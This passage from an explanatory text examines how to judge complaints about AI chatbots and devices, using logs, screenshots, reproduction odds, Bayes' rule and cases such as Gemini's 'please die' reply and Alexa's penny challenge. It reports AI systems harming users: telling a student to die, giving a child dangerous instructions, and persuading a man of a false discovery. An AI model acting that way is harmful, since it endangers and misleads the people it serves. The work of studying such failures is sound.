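A careless reading of the logs could also have wrongly discredited Danielle's report. Speech recognition software records its best guess at what was said, so a text record of this episode would presumably contain a request to send a message, a contact's name and a confirmation. The record would look the same if a customer had sent a message and forgotten about it. To discover that nobody had asked for anything, an engineer would have to listen to the audio or take her account seriously enough to doubt the text.

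The one remaining disagreement was that Danielle said the device gave no audible warning, while Amazon said it had spoken twice. Both could be right if the Echo asked its questions quietly in an empty room while the family talked next door. A log entry showing that a device played a sentence is good evidence that it made a sound but much weaker evidence that anyone heard it. Knowing the device's volume setting and location would have helped resolve the disagreement.

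### What the recorders in Toyotas showed

Records also contradict people's reports, and investigators of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars have published figures on how often. Between March and August 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, inspected 58 Toyota and Lexus vehicles after incidents in which someone had reported or suspected that the car sped up by itself. Investigators found most of them through complaints, police and news stories, and picked ones likely to have data in the *event data recorder*, a device that saves data from the last few seconds before a crash. In these cars, it stored readings every second from the speedometer, engine, accelerator and brake-light switch.

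NHTSA (2011) published a case-by-case table, and a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the work in *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. The cases divide as follows.

| What investigators concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Some other kind of crash, such as an inattentive or sleeping driver | 12 |
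| A floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| The driver most likely pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

The recorder showed no braking in 29 of the 39 wrong-pedal cases. In six more, braking began only in the last second or at the moment of impact. The remaining four showed more braking, and in one of them the driver was pressing both pedals. The accelerator readings showed steady or increasing pressure in 35 of the 39.

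The driver of a 2007 RAV4 complained that the car had sped out of control on the way home from work and wouldn't stop, with both pedals "compressed", until it hit a brick wall. Raw readings from the car's recorder, which NHTSA (2011) released separately, conflict with that account. The recorder had saved two sets of six readings, and all 12 showed the accelerator fully down and the brake off.

A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press harder when the car surges, and will remember braking as hard as they could. The car's recorder data will contradict only their belief about which pedal they pressed.

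The same kind of recorder supported the driver's account in the floor-mat case. A 2007 Lexus was approaching a highway exit at 57 miles per hour when, according to NHTSA's table, the driver meant to release the accelerator. The recorder showed that both the brake and the accelerator were held down, and investigators found physical evidence that the mat had trapped the accelerator. A regulator who assumed that people who report sudden acceleration always press the wrong pedal would have been wrong about this case.

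One reason for caution about the 39 is that the recorder gets its accelerator reading from the car's own pedal sensors, which were part of the system under suspicion. NASA engineers, whom NHTSA brought in to examine the electronics, identified a pair of sensor faults that could in theory make the recorder show a pressed accelerator with no foot on it, though they found no sign that this had happened on the road. The brake reading is more convincing because the brakes work independently of the throttle. A driver standing on the brake should have turned on the brake lights whatever the engine was doing.

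The 58 cases were also a selected group. *U.S. study finds driver error in most Toyota accidents* reports that most Toyotas made before 2007 stored no pre-crash data, while most complaints since 1999 were about incidents before 2007. The complaint count came from Safety Research & Strategies, a research firm partly funded by plaintiffs' lawyers. The firm objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the government reached its conclusions (Safety Research & Strategies, 2011). NHTSA later answered criticism of its wrong-pedal finding by citing the recorder data and the National Academies' judgment that the agency's reasoning was justified.

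The brake readings strongly support NHTSA's conclusion for most of the 39, but they don't show that two-thirds of all complaints about Toyotas came from drivers' mistakes. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in February 2011 that NASA had found no electronic flaw capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration. The department also confirmed two mechanical defects, pedals that stuck and pedals that floor mats could trap, for which Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles.

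### When a missing entry counts against the report

In five of the 58 incidents, the impact was too gentle to trigger the recorder. Those cars had no record of whether the driver braked, so the missing data was not evidence against anyone. Likewise, a missing entry in a chatbot's or toy's log counts against a report only to the extent that the log would have captured the event.

An engineer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much finding nothing in the log should lower the probability that a report is true. Suppose the engineer initially thinks the report is 50 percent likely to be true. If the log captures 99 percent of such events, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.01, and the probability drops to about 1 percent. If the log captures only 20 percent, the ratio is 0.8, and the probability drops only to about 44 percent. An engineer who doesn't know the capture rate can measure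 it by having colleagues take bears home and get the bears to say 100 things in ordinary use, then counting how many appear in the log.

Some events never reach the server. A toy might hold a few recorded phrases in its own memory and play one when nobody has touched it for a while. If one of the phrases is "I miss you!", the girl would have heard her bear say it, but the server log would have no record of it. An Echo listens for its wake word on the device, so a record that begins after it woke may leave out the words that woke it. If a filter replaces a reply before the toy speaks, the log may keep only the safe replacement, or only the original reply, which nobody heard.

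Other records existed but are no longer visible to the user. Many chatbots offer temporary chats that stay out of the user's history, and a frightened teenager may delete a conversation before telling anyone. The provider may still have a copy for a few weeks. An engineer who checks only the user's history should not report that the conversation never took place.

An intruder can be hard to find in a log even when every entry is accurate. A stranger with the owner's password may look like the owner, except perhaps for an unfamiliar phone or network address. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in the device may leave no trace in the company's records, which is a reason to examine the machine itself, as with the robot vacuums that hackers took over in 2024.

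The log also contains very little about the person. It won't show that the user hadn't slept for two days, or that a nine-year-old was using an adult's account. A reply that looks like harmless banter with an adult may have frightened the child who received it. Whoever reads the log needs to ask the family who was using the device, and shouldn't mark the complaint as mistaken just because the account's stated age is 34.

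Parents face a version of this problem when a provider promises to warn them. ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if it detects signs of self-harm. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2026 test of these alerts by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group. Its researchers registered four accounts to imaginary 13-year-olds, linked each to a parent account, and asked the same 30 questions about suicide, eating disorders and drugs from each one. The parent accounts in the UK and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The researchers checked the American and Canadian parent accounts for at least five days and found no warning.

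Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, and OpenAI argued that testers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. But the researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, so a parent who received no alert could not assume the conversation had been safe. A parent who says "I would have been told" is relying on the alerts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they work.

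### What the user can send

Users can't open the company's log, but they can supply their own evidence, which varies greatly in strength. Unaided memory is the weakest, because people tend to remember the gist of a conversation but not the wording. It still helps to write down what they remember immediately, with the time, because an engineer can use the notes to find the conversation in the log.

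A real screenshot preserves the wording much better than memory does. But anyone can alter a screenshot in a browser, and it usually shows a single screen, without what the user typed earlier. A company that receives one should ask for the rest of the conversation before judging the cause.

An exported chat history is stronger evidence than a screenshot. Several providers let users download their history as a file, which may include a time and an identifying code for each message. The user could edit this file too, but faking a long conversation consistently takes more work than faking one screen, and the provider can compare any message with its own copy. An export also shows how a conversation developed. The transcript kept by Allan Brooks, a Canadian, was long enough for others to see how ChatGPT persuaded him over three weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery.

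The best evidence an ordinary user can send is usually a share link to the provider's own copy of the conversation. Whoever is judging the report should open the link themselves and check the address, since a screenshot of a shared page can be faked like any other screenshot.

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults. After many ordinary questions and answers, Gemini addressed him as "human" and wrote, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." It ended by asking him to die. His sister was with him, and both told CBS News that the message had badly frightened them.

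Anyone could read the conversation, including the homework questions that came before this reply, through a public link on Google's site, so strangers didn't have to decide whether the Reddys were honest. If the Reddys had only described the reply from memory, it would have sounded made up or embellished. A student doing homework has no obvious reason to get such a reply, and the wording is close to what someone would write for a film about an evil computer.

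Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses and that this was one of them. It said that the reply had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. That settled whether Gemini had produced the message. But "nonsensical" is a poor description of a clear, grammatical message telling someone to die, and it doesn't explain why Gemini produced it. The statement also gave no estimate of how often this had happened to other people.

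A shared page may also omit custom instructions the user had saved or the contents of an uploaded file, either of which could have prompted a strange reply. The provider can check its own records for both. It can also take the page down, so anyone relying on a link should save a copy through an independent web archive the day they receive it.

### When the company holds the only copy

In the Portland case, Amazon's engineers read the log, and Danielle heard about it over the phone. The public has only her account of that call and Amazon's statements. With connected devices, the company that the complaint is about usually decides which records to look for, who reads them and what to tell the customer.

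A company's statement is stronger evidence if the company would probably have said something else had the facts been different. Amazon had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, so its admission is strong evidence that the fault occurred. A denial based on a log that nobody else had seen would have been much weaker evidence, because a company might deny the event whether or not it happened. Amazon's description of the event as "extremely rare" is stronger evidence than such a denial but weaker than the admission. Its engineers could have counted similar cases, but Amazon published no count and had an interest in calling the event rare.

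A company can make its denials more believable by giving the customer a copy of the session and a list of the records it searched. For a serious dispute, it could let an outside examiner search the original system, because a hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. One car in NHTSA's table had a recorder that did not appear to be the original, which nobody could have known from a printout of its data. Investigators were still looking for the original.

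Users can sometimes get records that a company doesn't volunteer. People in the European Union can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which it must normally provide within a month. A regulator or court can also order a company to preserve and produce records. But these processes take time, and companies keep many records only briefly.

OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was to keep ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, and to remove deleted conversations and temporary chats within 30 days. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default, or for up to 72 hours if the user had turned activity saving off. Conversations that human reviewers had read could stay for up to three years. Amazon kept Alexa voice recordings by default until the customer deleted them. Companies revise these periods often, so an investigator should look up the policy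 in force on the day of the event and assume the shortest period that could apply. If a user with saving turned off complains about a Gemini conversation on Friday evening, the conversation could be deleted before support staff read the complaint on Tuesday.

Courts have sometimes overridden such schedules. In May 2025, in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to preserve newly deleted conversations ended that September, and the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Some users' deleted chats therefore survived, but they were under a legal hold, so a support agent handling complaints could not simply search them.

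In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI. Her son had killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of which he had posted online. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full history. Without it, outsiders can judge the replies he chose to publish but can't tell how typical they were. OpenAI would have an advantage in a dispute over that question as long as it alone could read the rest.

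### Reading a child's conversations

There are good reasons to limit who can open these records. A child may have told a chatbot about being bullied, or about a parent who hits her. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to delete them when parents asked. An engineer checking a parent's report of a frightening voice would want the same kind of recording.

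A company can delete logs on schedule but make an exception as soon as a complaint arrives, keeping only those from the hours around the reported event. It can also require a second employee to approve access and record everyone who opens the file. A parent can give permission on behalf of a small child. US federal law also lets parents of children under 13 ask a covered service what information it has collected from their child.

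Privacy is harder to handle with teenagers. When a 15-year-old's parent complains about a chatbot, the parent may want the whole conversation, but the teenager may have been talking to it about that parent. OpenAI's alerts compromise by sending the parent a warning without the conversation. Similarly, an investigator can read the relevant part, ask the teenager what else to pass on, and then tell the parent whether the chatbot wrote what the complaint alleges. If the log shows that the teenager is in danger, safety comes before the teenager's wish for privacy.

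### The Character.AI bankruptcy

A record can also remain after the company that promised to protect it is gone. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company keeps every exchange on its servers. Giella (2026) confirmed in Newsweek's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the assets for sale included private chat histories.

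A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected on November 23 to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the records covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included sexual conversations that characters had drawn children into. Each chat came with the user's profile, network address and any risk score that Character.AI had assigned. Under the terms then proposed, the buyer would not have had to honor deletion requests. Rijo (2026) explained in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again.

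The company announced the winner on December 2. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, had bid over $32 million for the platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) disputes that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says adult users' information moves with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data do not transfer. The court still has to approve the sale. A hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the sale is expected to close around the end of the month.

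Leaving out the minors' accounts answers the attorneys general's most serious privacy objection, but could make complaints about harm to children harder to check. The announcement includes no plan for the records that stay with the bankrupt company. If a parent reports next year that a character made sexual advances to a 13-year-old in 2024, the conversation may no longer exist. The privacy objection also still applies to children who registered as adults, because their chats would go to the new owner.

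Character.AI has reminded users that they can export their data or delete their accounts. A family with a complaint should export the data and check that the file opens before deleting anything. If they have a lawyer or have already reported the matter to a regulator, they should also ask for a written order to preserve the company's copy. The export may not include the risk scores, which could show whether Character.AI had noticed a problem before the family did.

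## Trying to make the system do it again

When the log is gone, or the company won't show it to anyone, people usually try *reproduction*, which means getting the system to repeat the reported behavior under known conditions. An engineer at the toy company, or a journalist with a bear from a shop, could say "bye-bye" to the bear and see whether it begs them to stay. If it doesn't, the company will probably tell the family that it could not reproduce the problem, and the family will take this as a polite way of saying their daughter was mistaken. But failing to reproduce the behavior is often hardly any evidence against her report.

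### How many clean attempts it takes

Suppose the behavior appears in a fraction *p* of attempts, so each attempt has a 1 − *p* chance of not showing it. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, these chances multiply, and the chance that none of *n* attempts shows the behavior is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the behavior has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on each attempt, an engineer who tries 300 times has a 97 percent chance (0.9999^300) of never seeing it. She would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

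| True rate of the behavior | Chance of seeing nothing in 30 attempts | In 300 | In 3,000 | In 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

By Bayes' rule, 300 failed attempts to reproduce a behavior this rare should lower the probability that a report is true from 50 percent to about 49 percent. A claim that something happens often is much easier to refute. If the father had written that the bear begs his daughter to stay at about half of their goodbyes, ten goodbyes in a row without begging would have a 1 in 1,024 chance if he were right. It therefore helps to ask how often the behavior happened before deciding how many attempts to make.

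The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate were higher than about 3 divided by *n*, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean attempts, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, if children say goodbye to these bears a million times a month, the bears would beg them to stay 10,000 times a month, and the company could still truthfully report 300 clean tests.

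### What has to match

The formula assumes that the behavior could have appeared in every attempt. A test that leaves out whatever caused the behavior won't reproduce it, no matter how long the test runs.

| What must match | How a difference can spoil the test |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company may have replaced the model or fixed the fault since the event |
| System prompt | An engineer's test program may leave out the instructions that caused the behavior |
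| Persona and style | A polite default voice won't behave like Gork |
| Memory | A fresh account has no notes from earlier chats |
| Conversation length | A reply that came after two hours of talk may never follow a first message |
| Voice input | Typing bypasses the speech recognition, which may have misheard the child |
| Account age | The user's registered age, and how long the account has existed, can change which safeguards apply |

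Matching all of these is hard for anyone outside the company. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes a tester who was well into simulating a mental health crisis when ChatGPT asked which of two replies she preferred, as feedback on "a new version of ChatGPT". Two people with identical settings could therefore have been using different versions at the same time. In another test, staff sent the same schoolyard insult from two accounts. ChatGPT joked back on one and explained on the other why the word could be disrespectful. Someone who had seen only the second reply might have doubted a parent who reported the first.

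If the engineer isn't sure her setup matches the user's, she can't rule out the report just by repeating the test. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that her setup lacks whatever caused the behavior. Even if the report is true, she then has at least a 50 percent chance of never seeing the behavior, however many times she tries. If the report started with a 50 percent probability of being true, a million failed attempts could not lower that to less than 33 percent. She would usually learn more from 100 attempts in each of ten different setups than from 1,000 attempts in one.

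### The penny challenge

On December 26, 2021, Kristin Livdahl and her 10-year-old daughter had been doing physical challenges from a gym teacher on YouTube, and the girl asked Alexa for another one. Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and "touch a penny to the exposed prongs", which could have given her a serious electric shock. Livdahl was right beside her, according to Romper's *Mom Says Amazon Alexa Suggested Her Daughter Touch A Penny*, and the girl did not try it.

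Livdahl posted a screenshot of the activity history in her Alexa app, which showed the request, the answer and the website it came from. XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa’s web search results told a child to play* identifies the source as a January 2020 news article about a TikTok challenge. The article warned that the challenge was dangerous, but Alexa read out only the instructions. Amazon's support staff replied publicly within hours, and by late Monday Livdahl wrote that the company seemed to have fixed the problem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021). Amazon also confirmed the error to the BBC.

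When The Verge's reporters asked Alexa for a challenge on Tuesday, they got nothing similar, according to *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal ‘challenge’* (2021). Livdahl couldn't get Alexa to repeat the answer either. PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* describes asking about the penny challenge by name. Alexa didn't recognize it the first few times, then described a way of saving money, a definition that a member of the public had submitted hours after the story broke.

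Nobody concluded from these tests that Livdahl had made the story up, because she had the screenshot and Amazon had admitted the error. Without the screenshot and the admission, three failed attempts might have seemed to disprove the story. But once Amazon had removed the answer, the tests would have failed to reproduce it whether or not the girl's account was true. Their likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and they were evidence only about the fix.

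The Verge checked a similar report about Google in time to confirm it. In October 2021, a user complained that a search for "had a seizure now what" brought up a box of advice taken from a list of things *not* to do. When The Verge ran the same search in late December, the box no longer appeared.

A company should therefore try to reproduce a fault before fixing it. If the fault could injure a child, the company should fix the public version immediately but keep a private copy of the old one. Amazon would also have needed to save the search results, since Alexa's answer came from the web. Without these copies, outsiders can't check the company's claims about how common the fault was. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* quotes Amazon as saying that Alexa had given another set of wrong answers "a very small number of times". Amazon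 had already fixed those answers by then.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

An engineer who still has the old version can turn off the deliberate randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different replies.

The cause lies in how computers round numbers. A calculator that keeps only three digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token. Its rounding errors are far smaller, but the order of the additions can change from one run to the next.

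It changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of these differences. Willison (2025) quotes the research behind this explanation, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that batch sizes vary with the load on the server. The reply on a child's tablet can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

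These rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change can reverse their order, and all the later text depends on which one is chosen. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 matched once the server did its additions in the same order regardless of batch size. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one small model's accuracy on competition math problems varied with a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on batch size, while another model's accuracy varied by less than 3 points.

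Rounding is still a poor explanation for a shocking reply that seems to come from nowhere. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between runs and found significant changes for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, but negligible ones near 0 or 1. Rounding therefore leaves a very unlikely word very unlikely. But it can change an ordinary choice early in a conversation, such as whether the bear asks about school or breakfast, and the alarming line may be much more likely after one of those questions than the other.

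Engineers sometimes try to repeat a conversation by reusing its *seed*, the number that starts the program's sequence of random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the sampling, and that the server must also give the same result whatever other requests are in the batch. According to Morph, making the server do this takes about a third more computing, so a company may not want to do it for every conversation. If it did so only for investigations, the original conversation would still have run on the ordinary servers, and the replay might reliably produce a reply the child never heard. To estimate how often a behavior occurs, the engineer should leave the randomness on, since children will use the product that way.

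### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Few developers will make 3 million attempts to find a one-in-a-million behavior. The forecasting method from Jones and colleagues needs far fewer because it uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behavior. Two prompts may both get harmless replies even if one has a 1 in 50 chance of drawing a harmful reply and the other has a 1 in 50 million chance. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear.

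The researchers then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3, and the riskiest of 1,000 might have one of 1 in 100, or 10^−2. The number in the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. In the pattern the researchers found, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. It would be about 1.33 for 10,000 prompts and 0.89 for 100,000, which are chances of about 1 in 22 and 1 in 8. After testing only 1,000 prompts, the developer could therefore expect one user in 100,000 to type something that draws the behavior about one time in eight. The real method fits the trend to the ten riskiest prompts rather than to two points.

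The method can also estimate the chance that at least one of the prompts gets a bad reply. This is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), the earlier formula with a different probability for each prompt. The chance can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky.

Across all the misuse tests, 72 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. These forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

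Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, so their evidence doesn't cover going from 1,000 prompts to a billion. A forecast that relies on ten prompts also depends on which prompts happened to be in the test set. The most serious limit for complaints is that the method assumes the test prompts resemble what users will type. A thousand prompts written by adults in an office are a poor guide to what six-year-olds say to a toy bear. The toy company would do better to take its prompts from real goodbyes in its logs, where its privacy rules allow.

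### Adults posing as teenagers

Outsiders usually can't see a chatbot's token probabilities or run an old version of it, but they can test it by opening accounts and posing as children. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports more than 3,100 such exchanges with five AI therapy apps. The organization's tests of ChatGPT for Teens that October are more useful here because they include a before-and-after comparison and OpenAI disputed them in detail.

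On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts since July 13, and ran many of the same prompts again between August 25 and September 28. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. The accounts had registered ages from 13 to 17, with a few at 19, and some were linked to a parent's account.

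Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of its replies to those prompts before the new teen settings launched and 23 percent afterward. The share offering any resource fell from 77 to 74 percent, a difference of about six replies that could easily be chance, though the drop of about 20 in replies naming a hotline is harder to dismiss. The share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. The new settings did not necessarily cause these changes because, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

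According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true. The institute's testers got an unneeded crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies like those could raise the total number of hotlines displayed even while fewer appeared where psychiatrists wanted them.

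The sharpest dispute was about alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers aged 13 to 17 who were in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts in total. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a conversation is.

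OpenAI objected that the accounts had not been ready, telling the institute that alerts work only after a parent and teenager have been linked for about three hours. It then added this to its help page. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the controls were active. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. Fowler writes for Common Sense Media in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that alerts also failed "well beyond that window".

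The strength of this result depends on how many accounts had been linked long enough, which the institute did not say. If 12 had, getting no alerts would mean the true alert rate for such conversations was probably below about 22 percent, but if only five had, it could be as high as 45 percent. These figures come from the full formula because the rule of three is too rough for samples this small. Alerts for eating disorders didn't launch until September 10, so conversations about eating disorders before then could not have triggered one.

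The two older accounts don't settle the matter, because they had both a long history of sensitive conversations and enough time to finish linking. The institute could distinguish between the two explanations by linking a dozen new accounts, waiting a day, and then starting the conversations. Part of the finding still matters to parents despite OpenAI's objection. A family that links its accounts at dinner may have no working alerts that evening, and OpenAI did not warn parents of this on its help page until the institute complained.

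Testers also spent a week posing as young adolescents on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts and repeatedly gave their age as 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and that users get some added protections in the meantime. The test shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version, but the system might still have moved the accounts to the teen version later.

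Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh on them. Its testers' main weakness is that they are adults who know what they are looking for. They may push harder than most teenagers would, or miss a phrasing that only a 13-year-old would use. They also didn't test voice mode, so their results offer limited help in judging what a chatbot said aloud in a car or through a toy. Their percentages describe how ChatGPT answered these prompts and don't measure how often real teenagers get bad answers.

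### What a successful attempt proves

Reproducing the behavior once shows that the system is capable of it, whereas no number of failed attempts can prove that it is incapable. A success also supports the claim that the system tends to behave this way, which makes every report of the same behavior more credible. But people can still mishear or invent a reply that the system is able to give.

Reproducing the behavior supports a child's account more strongly if the behavior appears often. Suppose the engineer restores the right version and the bear begs her to stay in 40 of 100 goodbyes. A girl who says goodbye to it five mornings a week would have a 92 percent chance of hearing this at least once in a given week, even before anyone considers her report. If the engineer instead needs 30,000 attempts to see it three times, the girl's weekly chance is about 1 in 2,000, and the main evidence for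 her account is still her own report.

The method of testing matters too. Jones and colleagues point out that a search designed to force a behavior out of a model can find examples too rare to come up in practice. A tester who asks the bear to pretend to be lonely, and then reports that it sounded lonely, has shown very little. Once anyone publishes a prompt that works, someone who wants to make a false report can use it to get a genuine recording.

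Farah Nasser's leading question in the garage had a related problem. A better test would use the same version of Grok in the same model of car, with the Gork voice on and the adult setting off. Testers could repeatedly play a recording of children arguing about Ronaldo and Messi, without mentioning pictures. If Grok asked for a picture even once, xAI could no longer argue that Grok never does this unprompted, though it would not prove that Grok did so on that drive.

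## Combining many weak reports

If a second parent complains that the same kind of toy bear begged a child not to leave, this supports the tendency claim that these bears sometimes beg, which makes the first girl's account more believable. Several doubtful reports can make a tendency claim nearly certain, as long as the people making them didn't get the story from one another.

### Ten phone calls

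Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its bears beg children to stay. It phones families at random and asks what the bear says at goodbyes, without mentioning begging. If the bears have the fault, 30 percent of families would describe it, compared with 10 percent if they don't, through mishearing or bad memory. An answer that describes begging has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the answers are independent, the ratios multiply. Five such answers in a row have a combined ratio of 3^5, or 243, which raises the probability from 1 percent to 71 percent. Ten in a row raise it to 99.8 percent.

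Answers from families who heard nothing unusual also count, each with a ratio of 0.78 (70 percent divided by 90 percent). If three out of ten families describe begging, the combined ratio is about 4.7, and the probability rises only to 4.5 percent. A company that counted only those three would get 21 percent.

Complaints come only from people who choose to write, so nobody can list all the users who heard nothing. The company can instead compare the number of complaints with the number it would expect without a fault. In the earlier example with 100 million users, false reports arrived at an average of five a month, and a real fault added an average of five true ones. The chance of exactly ten reports in a month is 12.5 percent if the fault is real and 1.8 percent if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 7. Three such months in a row give a ratio of about 330, even though each report is no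 more likely to be true than false. This depends on knowing the usual number of false reports, because ten reports are no sign of a fault if ten false ones a month is normal.

*Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) discusses the philosopher C. I. Lewis's view that agreement between independent reports adds nothing unless each report has some credibility of its own. In terms of likelihood ratios, a report with no credibility has a ratio of 1, so multiplying the ratios of any number of such reports still gives 1.

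### Copies and rumors

Two reports are independent here if, once we know whether the fault exists, one doesn't help us predict the other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses Bayes' rule to show what happens without independence. Suppose a guru has a follower who believes whatever the guru believes. The follower will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees only 80 or 40 percent of the time, provided the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. In the company's survey, if one family started a story and four others repeated it, the combined ratio would be 3 instead of 243, and the probability of the fault would be about 3 percent.

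A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have seen the event separately, or may have checked the first person's account before agreeing. A parent who reads a warning about the bear, listens to the family's own bear for a week and then complains adds evidence, unlike a parent who only forwards the warning.

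*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, objects that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that his conclusion about rumors doesn't hold in general. Repeating a story could be evidence for it if people tended to pass on true stories and drop false ones. For warnings about children's apps, this tendency seems very weak, since thousands of parents forwarded the false one about Talking Angela.

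### Signs that reports are independent

Reports made before any publicity are more likely to be independent, and this is usually the easiest sign to check. Even then, two parents at the same school may have talked. Private contact is less likely when reports come from different countries or are in different languages.

Weak reports support each other most when they share an unusual detail that nobody had published. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, shows why with a lottery of 100 tickets. In one example, a witness's report leaves a 56 percent chance that ticket 2 won. A second witness, who is right three times in four, then names ticket 2 without knowing what the first one said. The probability rises to 99.7 percent because, as in Millican's lottery, a mistaken witness would rarely name that particular ticket. Similarly, if parents in Chicago and Lisbon both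 report that the bear offered to hide a child's shoes, coincidence is a poor explanation.

McGrew cautions that errors may not be spread as evenly over the many possible false stories as they would be in a lottery. The parents who heard "Islam is the light" from a Fisher-Price doll all listened to the same ambiguous babble, and could have made the same mistake without speaking to each other. Agreement about an odd sound is therefore weaker evidence than agreement about an odd sentence on a screen.

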